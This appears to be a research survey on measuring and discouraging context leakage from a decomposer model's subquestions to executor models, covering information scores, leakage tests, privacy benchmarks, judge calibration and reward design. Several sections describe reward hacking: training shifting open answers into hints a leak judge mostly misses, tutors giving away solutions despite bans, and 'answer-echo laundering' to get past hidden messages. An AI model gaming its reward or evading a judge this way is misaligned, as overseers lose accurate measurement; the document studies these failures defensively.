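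Fine-tuning a reader shows what it could learn to extract, so it suits cases where developers train the executors too. A frozen executor has not been trained to guess parent questions, so prompting matches its situation more closely. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) uses prompts instead of fine-tuning. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts usable information as a measure that depends on the observer and allows comparisons on a common scale of bits.

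### REV and RORA: new information or restatement

Researchers who grade written explanations also need to separate what an explanation adds from what the question and answer already say. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the sentence "Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" makes the answer easy to predict without explaining it.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use such a sentence as the baseline. Their software combines the question and answer into a "vacuous" statement. One fine-tuned model sees only that statement, and another sees it together with the explanation. Both predict the answer, which the researchers call the label:

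REV = log p(label | explanation, vacuous) − log p(label | vacuous)

A positive REV score means the explanation adds support for the label. On a set of commonsense questions, REV gave vacuous statements low scores, while two older measures based on accuracy gave them high ones. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters on 230 examples.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, objected that the baseline contains the answer. Given the vacuous statement, a model may already assign the label a probability near 1, so a good explanation would add almost no information. Their method conditions on the question alone and tries to remove the effect of words that give the label away.

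The researchers first train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. They reason that a small model can't follow an argument, so it will rely on words that give away the label. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible label. Finally, the researchers train an evaluation model on all the versions and penalise it for relying on features that change between them.

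The table gives average scores on yes/no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The last column is for a version that conditions on the question but does not remove giveaways.

| Explanation | REV | RORA | RORA without removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| The same facts plus a statement of the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.673 |
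| Question and answer combined into a statement | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| Statement of the answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.673 |

RORA scores the relevant facts about equally whether or not the answer is attached, as its designers intended. Its scores also correlated more strongly than REV's with people's ratings of individual explanations (0.36 versus 0.05).

For subquestions, though, the last column is the most useful. A statement of the answer is worthless as an explanation, but it is what a tester wants to detect in a subquestion. The version without removal gives such a statement 0.673, which is close to the maximum of about 0.69 for evenly balanced yes/no questions if the scores use natural logarithms, as seems likely. A leakage test should therefore keep the comparison between two readings and leave out RORA's correction.

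The baseline also has to change, to a clean subquestion. REV's baseline is a vacuous statement that contains both the question and the answer. With the equivalent baseline for subquestions, a decomposer could copy out the whole parent question and its answer and still score about zero.

REV also gives positive scores to explanations that support wrong answers. It gave reasoning from two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, average scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. This is useful for measuring leakage because a wrong hint lowers the probability of the right answer, which gives negative information if a tester scores only that answer. The tester should also score the answer the decomposer favours. The same formula works for a guess about one step, such as "I think it was 1878", with 1878 as the target.

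### Newer ways to estimate information

Recent methods use existing language models, so a tester doesn't have to train a predictor for each task. The simplest method takes probabilities directly from the model. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) describes GEM, which multiplies the probabilities a model gives to each successive token of a text, once with a related text in the prompt and once without. The difference between the logarithms of the two products estimates the pointwise mutual information between the two texts.

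Applied to subquestions, this would measure how well a reader can predict the parent question's exact words. Copied phrasing and punctuation would add bits, as would the meaning. The total would be lower for a reader who had worked out the parent question but would have phrased it differently.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, work in the other direction. In their systems, a "compressor" model summarises a long document and a "predictor" model answers a question from the summary. The two are comparable to a decomposer and executor. The researchers check how much more probable a summary is given its own document than given an average document from the sample:

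average of [log p(summary | own document) − log (mean of p(summary | document) over all N documents)]

All the probabilities are also conditional on the user's question. For subquestions, the parent questions would take the place of the documents. If the probabilities come from the decomposer itself, this method could even detect an arbitrary code in its wording that a reader wouldn't understand.

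The estimate can't exceed log N, which is about 4.3 bits for the 20 documents that He and colleagues use in several tests. On varied collections of documents, the larger compressors came close to the limit, presumably because even a modest summary is enough to identify its document. Unrelated parent questions would cause the same problem. If only one of them concerns the Tay bridge, even a clean subquestion about the bridge identifies its parent. The sample therefore needs parent questions that could all lead to the same clean subquestion.

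He and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter compressor wrote summaries 4.6 times shorter than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, with 5.5 times as much information per token. Length is therefore a poor substitute for measuring bits, including when setting a cap on message size.

Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, ask a language model for probabilities in words. They give the model one text and a short list of candidates for the other text, and the model divides 100% of the probability among the candidates. The list includes an "other" option so that the model doesn't have to assign all of the probability to the few candidates shown.

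They tested the method against human data. On word associations, where people had given more than 10,000 different responses, the "other" option raised the correlation between estimated and true rankings of conditional probabilities from 0.21 to 0.45. It made no difference on a task with only three possible labels, all of them listed.

The hardest part was often estimating the base rate, or how common a response is overall. When the researchers supplied the true base rates for word associations, the correlation for pointwise mutual information rose from 0.70 to 0.88. A surplus score doesn't need the base rate p(parent), because it compares two conditional probabilities. It still needs a good estimate of p(parent | clean), so some of the difficulty remains.

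One of Woodrow and Piech's case studies resembles guessing a parent question. A teacher wrote short summaries of 100 programming students, and the model had to judge which code belonged to the student in the summary. The teacher's summary scored higher than a generic one in 88.0% of comparisons, against 80.7% without the "other" option. GEM, run with an 8-billion-parameter model, scored the teacher's summary higher only 27.3% of the time, well below chance. Raw token probabilities can therefore be badly misleading on long texts, at least with a small model. Woodrow and Piech present the study as a proof of concept.

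### A recipe for surplus bits

The following procedure combines these methods. It is a proposal, and its components have been tested only on other tasks.

1. **Choose a reader.** Use the executor's own model, and repeat the test with a stronger one. Keep both fixed throughout.
2. **Write new parent questions.** For each one, add seven alternatives that would call for the same clean subquestion but differ in purpose, comparison or suggested answer.
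3. **Write a clean reference for each subquestion.** Start from the decomposer's actual wording and apply the deletion test. Have a second person do this independently for a sample.
4. **Ask for probabilities.** Show the reader the clean reference and the eight candidate parent questions in random order, with an "other" option. Repeat with the actual subquestion added.
5. **Calculate the surplus.** Take log₂ p(parent | sub, clean) − log₂ p(parent | clean) for the true parent question, then average over many cases.
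6. **Score the answer separately.** Give the reader the parent question and the clean reference, and measure how much the actual subquestion changes the probabilities of the right answer and of the decomposer's preferred answer.
7. **Repeat with a reference decomposer.** Give it the same instructions and parent questions, and compare the two averages.

For example, suppose the reader gives the true parent question a probability of 0.10 after the clean reference and 0.60 after the actual subquestion. The surplus is log₂(0.60/0.10), or about 2.6 bits. Complete certainty would give only 3.3 bits, so measuring larger leaks requires a longer list of candidates.

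Some subquestions with known contents should go through the same test. An actual subquestion identical to its reference should score about zero, and a full copy of the parent question should score close to the maximum. If either score is far off, there is a problem with the prompt or the reader.

Woodrow and Piech replace probabilities of exactly zero with one in a million before taking logarithms. If the reader's probability fell from 0.25 to that value, a single case would score about −18 bits and could dominate the average. A higher minimum, such as 0.01, reduces this effect, and the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

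The reader recognises the parent question from a list of candidates, which is easier than thinking of it without one, as an executor would have to. The score is therefore closer to a measure of what the wording reveals than of what an executor would infer from it. Testing whether executors act on this information requires changing the wording and observing their answers.

### How far to trust the number

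Certifying a large amount of mutual information takes an impractical number of samples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) studied methods that give a lower bound on the true mutual information with 99% confidence for any distribution. They proved that with N samples, this bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 27 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

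They suggest estimating each uncertainty separately and taking the difference, as the recipe does. Each estimate tends to be too high, so the difference can be too high or too low. Usable information avoids the general limit by restricting which prediction rules the reader can use, and Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for it. But those bounds are tight only when the set of prediction rules is simple, and a large language model's set is not.

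**The reader affects the score.** When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared scores from different models, the correlations exceeded 0.80 on one dataset but were only between 0.40 and 0.65 on another. A stronger reader may find more surplus because it can use a hint that a weaker reader misses, or less because it can predict so much from the clean reference that the extra wording adds little. Averaging repeated runs won't correct a reader's mistakes. In one of Woodrow and Piech's tests, ten runs of the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the truth.

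Very small readers are especially risky. He and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters could give nonsense a high probability, so they mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion to score the summaries. For fine-tuned readers, overtraining is a risk. In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, it sharply reduced usable information but barely changed accuracy, because the probability the models gave the right label fell before they began to choose wrong ones. A reader fine-tuned on one decomposer's subquestions also can't score another's fairly, since the measure assumes that the training and test cases come from the same distribution.

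**Memorised questions distort the score.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the incomplete text. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model exactly reproduced the rest of any problem on a newer benchmark.

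A reader like this Qwen model might recall the whole parent question from a distinctive phrase in the clean reference. The actual subquestion would then add little information, and the surplus would look too small. If only the actual subquestion's fuller wording triggered the recall, a few extra words would appear to carry a lot of information. That figure could be accurate for an executor that had memorized the same question, but it wouldn't apply to new problems. The recipe therefore requires newly written parent questions.

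**The reference determines what counts as surplus.** If the clean reference in the bridge example mentioned the comparison with the Brooklyn Bridge, the surplus in a full copy would fall from 2 bits to 1. If it left out the word "present", the test might count needed context as a leak. Chen, Brahman and colleagues tried only one way to construct their baseline and left the effect of alternatives to future work. For subquestions, a tester can score the same cases against two independently written references and report both results.

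Substituting a reference decomposer's wording requires no human effort, but the test would then miss any unneeded context that both decomposers include. Gunjal and Durrett found that prompted models add such context too. The two decomposers may also split the problem differently, leaving no matching subquestion to compare.

**Scores for overlapping subquestions don't add up.** Suppose one subquestion asks about the Tay bridge and another about the Brooklyn Bridge, and both mention that the asker thinks the Tay bridge opened first. Each reveals the asker's guess, which is worth 1 bit, but together they still reveal only that 1 bit. The correct total counts the second subquestion's information only after taking account of the first:

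I(parent; sub₁, sub₂ | clean) = I(parent; sub₁ | clean) + I(parent; sub₂ | sub₁, clean)

Here "clean" stands for both clean references. A simple sum can also be too low, since harmless subquestions can add up.

When every subquestion goes to a fresh executor, each subquestion needs its own score, because the total can miss a failure of isolation. If the Tay subquestion mentions the comparison with the Brooklyn Bridge, its executor learns 1 surplus bit. But someone who reads both clean references already knows about the comparison, so the total for the pair includes no surplus. The joint calculation is for executors that are reused.

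## Testing whether executors receive and use surplus context

Surplus bits measure how much a subquestion reveals to a chosen reader, but not whether executors notice that information or answer differently because of it. Five tests come closer to showing this, and all of them need a reference decomposer for comparison. Reconstruction and answering from the subquestion alone examine existing wording, while blind rewriting, planted cues and irrelevant edits change something and look for an effect.

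### Reconstruction

A separate model reads one subquestion and guesses the parent question. The tester can count the details the model gets right, or give it a list of possible parent questions and record how highly it ranks the true one. As a control, the model also guesses from a clean version of the subquestion. The score is how much better it does with the original subquestion than with the clean one.

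*Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi et al., 2026) applied a similar test to a trained decomposer. In the paper's system, a small local model turns a confidential question into nine subquestions for an outside model, and a local model combines the replies. For biomedical questions, the instructions forbid naming specific genes, diseases or drugs. In the leakage test, an attacker model reads the subquestions and ranks several passages by how likely each is to be the source of the original question. The score is the average of 1 divided by the true passage's rank, so it is 100% if the true passage always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

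Training the decomposer only on how closely the final answers matched reference answers gave a score of 33.4%, against 30.1% without this training. This evidence comes from a decomposer trained with a reward close to outcome reward, but the difference is small, and Yao and colleagues report no uncertainty for it. The attacker also read all nine subquestions together, so the result doesn't measure how much any one of them revealed.

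*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a comparable system, a research agent that reads private company documents and searches the web. An adversary model sees only the web searches and tries to work out what the agent is researching and what the documents contain. After the researchers trained the agent to find and select the right documents, with no penalty for leaking, it completed 59.3% of tasks, up from 48.7%, and the adversary recovered private information in 51.8% of tasks, up from 34.0%. Leakage also rose in two other small models.

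In that study, the agent was rewarded for retrieval rather than final answers, and its messages went to a search engine. The trained agent also made 7.4 web searches per task instead of 3.8, which gave the adversary more to read. Testers should therefore count the subquestions and also score each one separately.

Reconstruction can't show that an executor used what the guesser found. It also misses a harmful guess about a single step, such as "I think it was 1878".

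### Answering from the subquestion alone

In this test, an executor reads one subquestion and tries to give the final answer to a parent question it has never seen. "Yes" or "no" would have little meaning without the parent question, so the tester writes out the options, leaving out the parent question's other details. For the bridge question, the options could be "the Tay bridge opened before the other bridge" and "the Tay bridge opened after the other bridge".

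The score is how much more often the executor picks the right option with the decomposer's wording than with clean wording. The clean control is needed because the options themselves reveal some information, and because some necessary subquestions, such as "Is 1887 earlier than 1883?", give away most of the answer however they are worded. Testers should also record how often the executor picks the answer the decomposer favours, since an executor that follows a wrong hint becomes less accurate.

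The test doesn't distinguish an answer that the decomposer dictated from one that the executor worked out using leaked background. It also misses leaked background that doesn't affect the final answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with the same problem as REV and RORA, that a written explanation can help a reader predict a model's answer just by stating it. They trained a second model, the simulator, to predict the answer from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking. They then measured how much adding the explanation to the question improved the predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two results:

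LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 20 raise it from 60% to 65%. The overall gain is 29 points. The leakage-adjusted gain weights the two groups equally so that the larger one doesn't dominate the score, which gives (35 + 5) / 2 = 20 points.

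Adjusting for leakage can reverse which explanations score higher. On one set of commonsense questions, the simulator predicted a model's answers 92.3% of the time when given the model's explanations, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human ones 14.7. The model's explanations evidently helped mainly by revealing the answer.

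The gain from the decomposer's wording of subquestions is final accuracy with that wording minus final accuracy with clean wording. If the gain appears only when a subquestion reveals the final answer, the executors probably aren't doing their own step any better. If it also appears with other subquestions, the decomposer may have learned to supply needed context.

Testers should report the leak rate alongside this score because leakage is a fault in a subquestion, though Hase and colleagues didn't treat it as one in an explanation. The equal weighting also makes the score less reliable when nearly everything leaks. In one of their datasets, about 97% of the human explanations leaked, so the remaining 3% determined half of the score.

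### Blind rewriting

A blind rewriter reads one subquestion and asks for the same thing as plainly as it can. Executors answer the new versions, the rest of the system stays the same, and the tester records the fall in final accuracy. (A developer could also leave the rewriter in place permanently as a safeguard.)

Rewriting is likely to lower accuracy somewhat even without leakage, because a rewriter that hasn't seen the parent question will sometimes drop needed context. Rewriting a reference decomposer's subquestions too controls for this. Suppose rewriting lowers a trained decomposer's accuracy from 73% to 60% and the reference decomposer's from 55% to 51%. The trained decomposer's extra fall of 9 points is a rough estimate of how much it gained from wording that the rewriter removed.

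Some of that wording may not be surplus, since the rewriter may also remove useful findings like those in Ruan and colleagues' experiment. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build software agents, offers a way to sort such failures. It counts a failure as a hand-off loss if the orchestrator had a required detail but never passed it on, and as an implementation error if the sub-agent received the detail and still made a mistake. A tester can classify failures after rewriting in the same way, and set aside those in which the rewriter removed something the executor needed.

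Gurung and colleagues used an automatic filter to delete the company's name, and other names and figures the agent had seen in the private documents, from the agent's web searches. For the agent trained without a privacy penalty, the filter cut leakage from 51.8% to 17.1% of tasks and lowered success only from 59.3% to 57.1%. Most of the leaked information apparently contributed little to success, so leakage can grow during training even when the recipient gains little from it.

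That is also the main limitation of blind rewriting, which detects surplus context only if it changes the result. If a hint is wrong, removing it can raise accuracy. The rewriter may also keep a hint because it looks like a real requirement. "It was probably before 1883" could be the decomposer's guess or a fact from the parent question, and a rewriter that hasn't seen the parent question can't tell which.

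### Planted cues

The tester prepares three versions of each parent question: one with no suggested answer, one that suggests a particular answer, and one that suggests the opposite. The decomposer writes subquestions for all three. The tester measures what share of the subquestions reflect the suggestion and how much the suggestion changes the executors' answers. Running the version without a suggestion twice shows how much those answers vary by chance.

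Comparing the subanswers directly could settle whether the suggested answers in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment acted through the decomposer, because the combining model would not affect the result.

A decomposer can pass this test and still leak its own guesses, because the test tracks only the planted suggestion. It could also respond to a suggestion by changing which questions it asks. If it asked only for evidence that supports the suggested answer, every subquestion could look neutral and every subanswer could be correct.

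### Irrelevant edits

The tester changes a detail of the parent question that one subquestion doesn't need, then checks whether that subquestion changes. In the bridge example, the tester could replace the Brooklyn Bridge with London's Tower Bridge, which opened in 1894. The clean question about the Tay bridge should stay the same, but the hint would probably become "before 1894", which happens to be right.

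Models phrase things differently from one run to the next, so the tester needs several subquestions from each version of the parent question. A judge then tries to sort the subquestions by version, and the score is how far its accuracy exceeds chance. As a control, the tester also edits a detail that the subquestion needs, such as which Scottish bridge it asks about. If the judge can't detect that change, it is unlikely to notice a subtle one.

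The edit has to be irrelevant to the subquestion, and some edits only look irrelevant. If the replacement bridge had also opened in 1887, for example, the subquestion's wording should change to ask for a full date. The test also misses fixed phrases, because a decomposer that always writes "This is for a comparison of two bridges" will still write it after the edit.

A positive result shows that the wording depends on the edited detail, but not that an executor can use it. Wording can carry information that a reader doesn't notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret, yet decoders recovered information about it from the models' text.

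### The five tests on the bridge question

The table gives the expected results for the four versions of the Tay bridge subquestion. These predictions follow from the wording and aren't experimental findings.

| Test | Clean | With background | With a hint | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Not caught | Caught | Caught if the guesser connects 1883 with the Brooklyn Bridge | Caught |
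| Answer from the subquestion alone | Not caught | Caught if the executor knows both dates | Caught as a lean towards the wrong answer | Caught |
| Blind rewriting | Not caught | Probably missed, since accuracy shouldn't change | May show up as a rise in accuracy | Caught only if the executor used the extra text |
| Planted cue | Not caught | Missed | Caught if the hint follows the asker's guess | Caught |
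| Irrelevant edit | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The irrelevant edit detects the most extra text here, but it can't show whether any of that text did harm. The planted cue misses the background sentence, which names the other bridge without favouring either answer. For the hint, running the planted cue alongside the answer test would show both the source and the direction of the executor's bias.

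### Scoring messages for private details

Privacy researchers already measure how much information one model passes to another. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a trusted local model reads a user's request and writes a prompt for a stronger outside model. The local model then uses the reply and the original request to write the final response. The two models resemble a decomposer and an executor, although the local model sends only one message and the aim is privacy.

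They scored the system on two measures. Quality is the share of final responses that a judge model considered at least as good as ChatGPT's original response to the full request. The judge compared each pair in both orders because the order can sway it. Leakage is

private details found in the prompt ÷ private details in the user's request

so a prompt that repeats one of three names has a leakage score of 33%. The best version scored 85.5% on quality and 7.5% on leakage. Sending the full request to the outside model scored 88.2% on quality, and sending it with the private details blacked out scored 77.2%. A carefully written prompt therefore recovered most of the quality lost by blacking out details.

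Li and colleagues had software search for better instructions, using a combined score that rewarded quality and penalised leakage. For the smallest local model, quality rose from 41.2% to 58.0%, but leakage also rose, from 27.8% to 39.3%. The combined score can improve even when leakage rises, so quality and leakage should be reported separately.

PAPILLON's leakage score counts private details whether or not the outside model needs them, and ignores surplus details that aren't private. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, come closer to separating needed from surplus context by labeling the parts of a request that the task needs and the sensitive parts that it doesn't. Mentioning a peanut allergy is necessary in a question about hiking snacks, but not in one about renaming computer files. They count the unneeded details that the prompt includes and the needed details that it leaves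 out. Testers would have to label context separately for each subquestion, since a date that one executor needs may be surplus for another.

When the local model can send several prompts, *Privacy-R1* (2025) counts a detail as leaked if it appears in any of them. This measure suits a reused executor, but with fresh executors it would give too little information about which one received the detail.

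*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents working in teams leak sensitive facts. Each of its 1,000 scenarios has a set of sensitive facts, typically 29, of which experts judged about three necessary for the task. Messages between agents contained at least one unnecessary sensitive fact in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for the final outputs. In 41.7% of runs, such facts appeared in a message or the shared memory but not in the final output, so checking only final outputs would miss those leaks.

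The exact leakage rate is uncertain. In the main experiment, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, but a smaller test of four software frameworks found 28% to 35%. The agents were prompted, so the figures also don't measure the effect of outcome reward.

The software that connects the agents can matter even more. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with several team structures. Overall leakage stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the rate at which information reached the agents added by larger structures rose from 0% to 52.2%. Changing the framework alone made a 150-fold difference to leakage. Comparisons between decomposers therefore need to use the same software throughout and score each recipient separately.

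### Calibrating a model judge

Most of these scores depend on a model deciding whether a message reveals something, because simple text matching isn't enough. In a labelled test of 1,000 passages, El Yagoubi and colleagues found 8% of leaks by searching for planted marker strings and 18% after adding patterns such as card numbers. Adding a model judge raised the detection rate to 93.4%, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean passages.

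When the tester raises the judge's threshold, the judge gives fewer false alarms but misses more leaks. On a smaller set of 200 passages, the judge missed 2.8% of leaks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of clean passages at a low threshold, compared with 21.3% and 1.2% at a high one.

Even an accurate judge can mislead when leaks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 subquestions leak. A judge that finds 93.4% of leaks and wrongly flags 4.8% of clean subquestions would report about 47 real leaks and 46 false ones. The tester can correct the overall rate if both error rates are known:

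true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.092 − 0.048) ÷ (0.934 − 0.048), or about 5%. The correction doesn't identify which reports are false, so people still have to check individual cases.

It also assumes that the error rates stay the same, but training could change them. If a decomposer starts hinting at answers instead of stating them, the judge may miss more leaks, and the reported rate could fall while leakage stays the same. People should therefore label a new sample of subquestions at several points during training. In Li and colleagues' check, people agreed with the judge on 86% of 50 prompts, and most of the disagreements were false alarms, which gives a sense of the agreement to expect.

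The choice of judge can determine whether an effect is visible. Gurung and colleagues ran the same web searches through two models, each of which acted as both adversary and judge. With StepFun-3.5-Flash, the adversary identified the research question in 51.3% of tasks before training and 71.0% after. With Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 96.3% and 99.0%, because the high starting rate left almost no room for an increase. The two models gave much closer results on whether the searches revealed specific private answers, with rates rising from 19.0% to 27.3% for StepFun and from 18.0% to 29.3% for Claude. Reconstruction scores are probably more reliable when the guesser ranks a fixed list than when a judge decides whether a free guess is close enough.

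### The missing experiment

The studies by Yao and by Gurung each cover part of the experiment needed here. The full version would start with one decomposer whose instructions forbid surplus context. Researchers would train one copy on outcome reward and a second copy on the same problems for the same number of updates, but reward the second only for writing subquestions in a valid format. The untrained original would serve as the reference, and the second copy would show whether training changes the wording even when final answers don't affect the reward.

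The executors, the combining model, the blind rewriter and the judges would stay fixed. The test problems should be new, and the researchers should repeat the training several times with different random seeds. They should try a strong and a weak executor, since a decomposer gains most from dictating answers when it is stronger than the executor.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would report final accuracy, the number and length of subquestions, all five test scores for both copies, and the reference decomposer's scores for comparison. Testing only at the end could miss the most informative period, because in Gurung and colleagues' experiment, leakage rose sharply within the first 20 of 100 training steps and dropped slightly near the end. With one subquestion from each of 300 problems, a rise in planted cues from 20% to 30% would be nearly three times its standard error, but a rise to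 23% would be indistinguishable from noise.

| Change under outcome reward, relative to the other two decomposers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises and all five scores stay level | The decomposer splits problems better or supplies more of the needed context |
| Reconstruction and irrelevant-edit scores rise, but blind rewriting costs no more accuracy | Subquestions contain more surplus context, but executors gain little from it |
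| Executors can more often give the final answer from one subquestion, and blind rewriting costs more accuracy | Executors increasingly rely on leaked answers |
| Planted cues reach more subquestions and shift more subanswers | The decomposer passes on users' suggestions, and executors follow them |
| Only the cost of blind rewriting rises | The rewriter removes needed context, or the other tests miss a leak |

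In the last case, the researchers would have to read the original and rewritten subquestions side by side, starting with the problems where rewriting turned a right answer into a wrong one.

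## Changing the reward to discourage leakage

Outcome reward rises when surplus context in a subquestion helps produce a correct final answer, and it includes no penalty for that context. Developers can penalize leaks, change the test so that leaks no longer raise the reward, keep the decomposer close to a reference, or stop training it on final answers. The experiments on these methods used tutors, prompt rewriters and other comparable pairs of models, not decomposers writing isolated subquestions.

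### Penalising detected leaks

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty whenever a judge finds a leak:

reward = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − w × (1 if the judge detects a leak, otherwise 0)

In the earlier example with three subquestions, surplus context raised the success rate by 0.217. If the judge catches half of the attempts that leak, leaking costs 0.5 × w on average. Clean wording then earns more only if

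w > 0.217 / 0.5 ≈ 0.43

False alarms raise this threshold because they penalize some clean attempts too. If the judge also flags 5% of clean attempts, w must exceed 0.217 / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 0.48.

A very large weight isn't a safe choice either. Suppose a needed phrase raises both the success rate and the chance of a false alarm by 5 percentage points. Once the weight w passes 1, training favours leaving the phrase out.

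The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every kind of leak equally often. Suppose it catches 90% of openly stated answers and 10% of subtle hints, and that either kind of leak adds 0.217 to the success rate. If the two are equally common at first, the judge catches half of all leaks, and a weight of 0.5 looks sufficient. But at that weight, stating the answer lowers the expected reward by 0.233, while hinting raises it by 0.167. Training would therefore replace open answers with hints that the judge mostly misses. Deterring the hints would take a weight above 2.17.

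Research on tutoring models gives some evidence that the measured effect of a leakage penalty depends on the judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that penalties sharply cut the leak rate they measured in their tutors. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) later tested TutorRL-7B, a tutor from that project, and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it started from. The two studies used different judges and test conditions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who relied only on the judge used in training could badly overestimate how much a penalty had reduced leakage.

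Developers can let the penalty's weight change during training instead of fixing it in advance. *IR³* (2026) describes a penalty that grows when detected reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers didn't want) exceeds a ceiling and shrinks when it falls below. This removes some of the guesswork in choosing a weight, but the ceiling applies only to detected cases. If the ceiling is 2% of subquestions, the true leak rate could reach 4% with a judge that catches half of all leaks, and 20% with one that catches a tenth.

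Huang and colleagues used a stricter rule to train a model that rewrites private requests before sending them to an outside model. Any detected leak of an unneeded sensitive detail sets the whole reward to −1. Otherwise the reward is

(share of needed details kept)^α × brevity factor

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the first few details count for more than the last few. The brevity factor is 1 up to a target length and exp(1 − length ÷ target) beyond it, so a rewrite twice as long as the target keeps 37% of its reward. Without this factor, the rewriter could increase its reward by padding its text to cover more of the needed details.

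Developers could combine the same rule with outcome reward. A right answer would earn 1, a wrong one 0, and a detected leak −1. In the three-subquestion example, clean wording would earn more on average if the judge caught at least 13% of leaking attempts. This would work with a much weaker judge than a penalty of 0.43 would require, but the hints that the judge catches only 10% of the time would still earn more than clean wording.

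Huang and colleagues' own reward avoids this pressure because training doesn't use the outside model's answer, so a leak that would help the outside model doesn't earn the rewriter a higher reward. But the reward requires labels for the needed and unneeded details in every request. The researchers also measured leakage with the same two kinds of text matching that they used in the reward, so their test could miss leaks that the rewriter had learned to phrase in ways the matching doesn't detect.

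According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Kimi's developers waited until late in training to remove the extra rewards for parallel work and finished subtasks, so that the orchestrator couldn't exploit them. Removing these rewards also gives the orchestrator one less reason to make subtasks easier by including extra information. But a leakage penalty has to stay until the end of training, because the reward for final success also stays and can still encourage leakage.

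### Making leaks useless

Developers can reward a result that a leak doesn't improve, instead of penalising the leak. Macina and colleagues built a tutor-training method called Eduardo around this idea. The 2025 tutors could earn reward by stating the answer, because the student then tried the same problem with the tutor's messages still in view.

Eduardo tests the student on a new variant of the problem. If the conversation was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask about 34,034. The software also replaces every tutor message with the word "(hidden)", so the student can reread only its own messages.

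The researchers made 8,671 such pairs by having Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite existing problems. They kept a variant only if the same model, starting afresh, reached the intended answer. The student was again Llama-3.1-8B. It attempted each variant 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. When its solve rate rose, the tutor's main reward was the share of the possible improvement that it had achieved:

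gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 28% to 46%, for example, is a gain of 0.25. The reward shrank if the tutor's writing or reasoning was too long.

Macina and colleagues added two pass/fail gates, each decided by three votes of a judge model. One required everything the tutor said to be correct. The other forbade handing over the solution, which included naming the key method before the student had tried anything, even as a question. A tutor that failed either gate received −0.2 in place of its reward.

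They then trained 4-billion-parameter tutors, each with one part of the method removed, and tested each on 494 problems. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model rated the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's.

| Version | Gain on the new variant | Solutions handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
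| Tested on the original problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's messages left visible | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, even though doing so no longer increased the reward and the prompt prohibited stating the answer first. The student gained about the same amount whether or not the tutor gave away the solution, so the reward did not train the tutor to stop.

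Testing on a new variant of the problem also helped. When the gates were kept but the test used the original problem, the tutor gave away the solution in 47% of conversations, compared with 31% under the full method. Presumably a gate works better when the rest of the reward doesn't favor giving away the solution.

The 13% in the last row is misleading because 27% of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away. Those turns were empty because the tutor's private reasoning had used up the space. The same thing happened in 70% of the untrained model's turns, so the experiment can't show whether training without gates increased telling or preserved it.

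Each version was trained only once. The correctness gate also rejected tutors that asked students to repeat dictated content, so the ban on handing over solutions may not explain all of the drop from 61% to 31%. Even with the full method, the tutor of this size still did a good deal of telling, while the 27-billion-parameter tutor did it in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training.

During development, some tutors got around the hidden messages by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the text that the student could reread. Macina and colleagues call this answer-echo laundering. An executor can do the same for a decomposer by repeating a guess from the subquestion as though it had worked out the answer.

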